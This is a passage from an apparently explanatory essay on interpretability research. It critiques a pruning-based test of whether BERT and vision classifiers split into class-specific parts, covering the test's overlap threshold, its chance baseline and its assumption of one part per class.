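- For any two copies, the units that both keep make up at most half of the units that either keeps. This ratio is their overlap.
- Every copy is at least 30 per cent smaller than the original.

They tested a small version of the language model BERT on sorting texts into the 14 categories of DBPedia and the four of AG News. The table also includes Wanda, an existing method for deleting weights.

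| Task and method | Disagreement near boundaries | Overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, learned deletions | 5.2% | 0.36 | pass |
| AG News, learned deletions | 21.3% | 0.40 | fail |
| DBPedia, Wanda (single weights) | 1.0% | 0.99 | fail |

The last row shows why the test needs a condition on overlap. Wanda preserves the classifications almost perfectly, but it keeps nearly the same weights for every class, so it hasn't separated anything. Two image classifiers, a ResNet and a vision transformer, failed in every configuration. Lee and colleagues found that they could preserve the classifications near the boundaries or keep the copies distinct, but not both.

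Lee and colleagues say in their abstract that language transformers largely preserve their decision boundaries under decomposition, while vision models often don't. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one pass and one failure on language tasks. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that it would take a controlled study to find out why the results differ. The result also depends on the threshold, since AG News would pass if the limit on disagreement were 25 per cent.

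Even the pass is weaker evidence of natural parts than it seems. If we kept a random half of the units in each copy, two copies would share a quarter of all units and together cover three quarters, so their overlap would be about 0.33. An overlap of 0.36 is therefore no better than chance. A useful comparison would be how much classification worsens when the halves are random, because a network with a lot of spare capacity could tolerate many different deletions without having a separate part for each class. The 14 copies also contain about seven times as many units as the original, so they don't divide it the way neurons or weight components do.

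A failure is just as hard to interpret, because Lee and colleagues decide in advance that there should be one part per class. They suggest that the vision models failed because their classes share many features. But an edge detector that serves all ten classes could be an excellent natural part, and the limit on overlap penalises sharing it. So a network that doesn't separate by class under this procedure may still have parts.

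Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in their work on weights that one first has to accept that separable mechanisms exist outside toy networks. In Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, only some pairs of tasks separated well, which suggests that separability can vary within one network.

A network might also have parts that exist only locally. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether a network could be explainable on each of many small regions of its data without any single explanation holding for all of them. Researchers could test this by trying to combine the parts that explain different regions. If the combinations kept failing, however carefully the researchers chose the parts, there might be no global decomposition.

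Failing to find parts will never be conclusive, since the method may be at fault, but success would be more informative. Suppose someone divided a large language model into components, only a small fraction of which mattered on any input, and the division survived a long adversarial search. This would be strong evidence that the model has natural parts, but it would not show that they are the only ones, because a different division might pass the same test.
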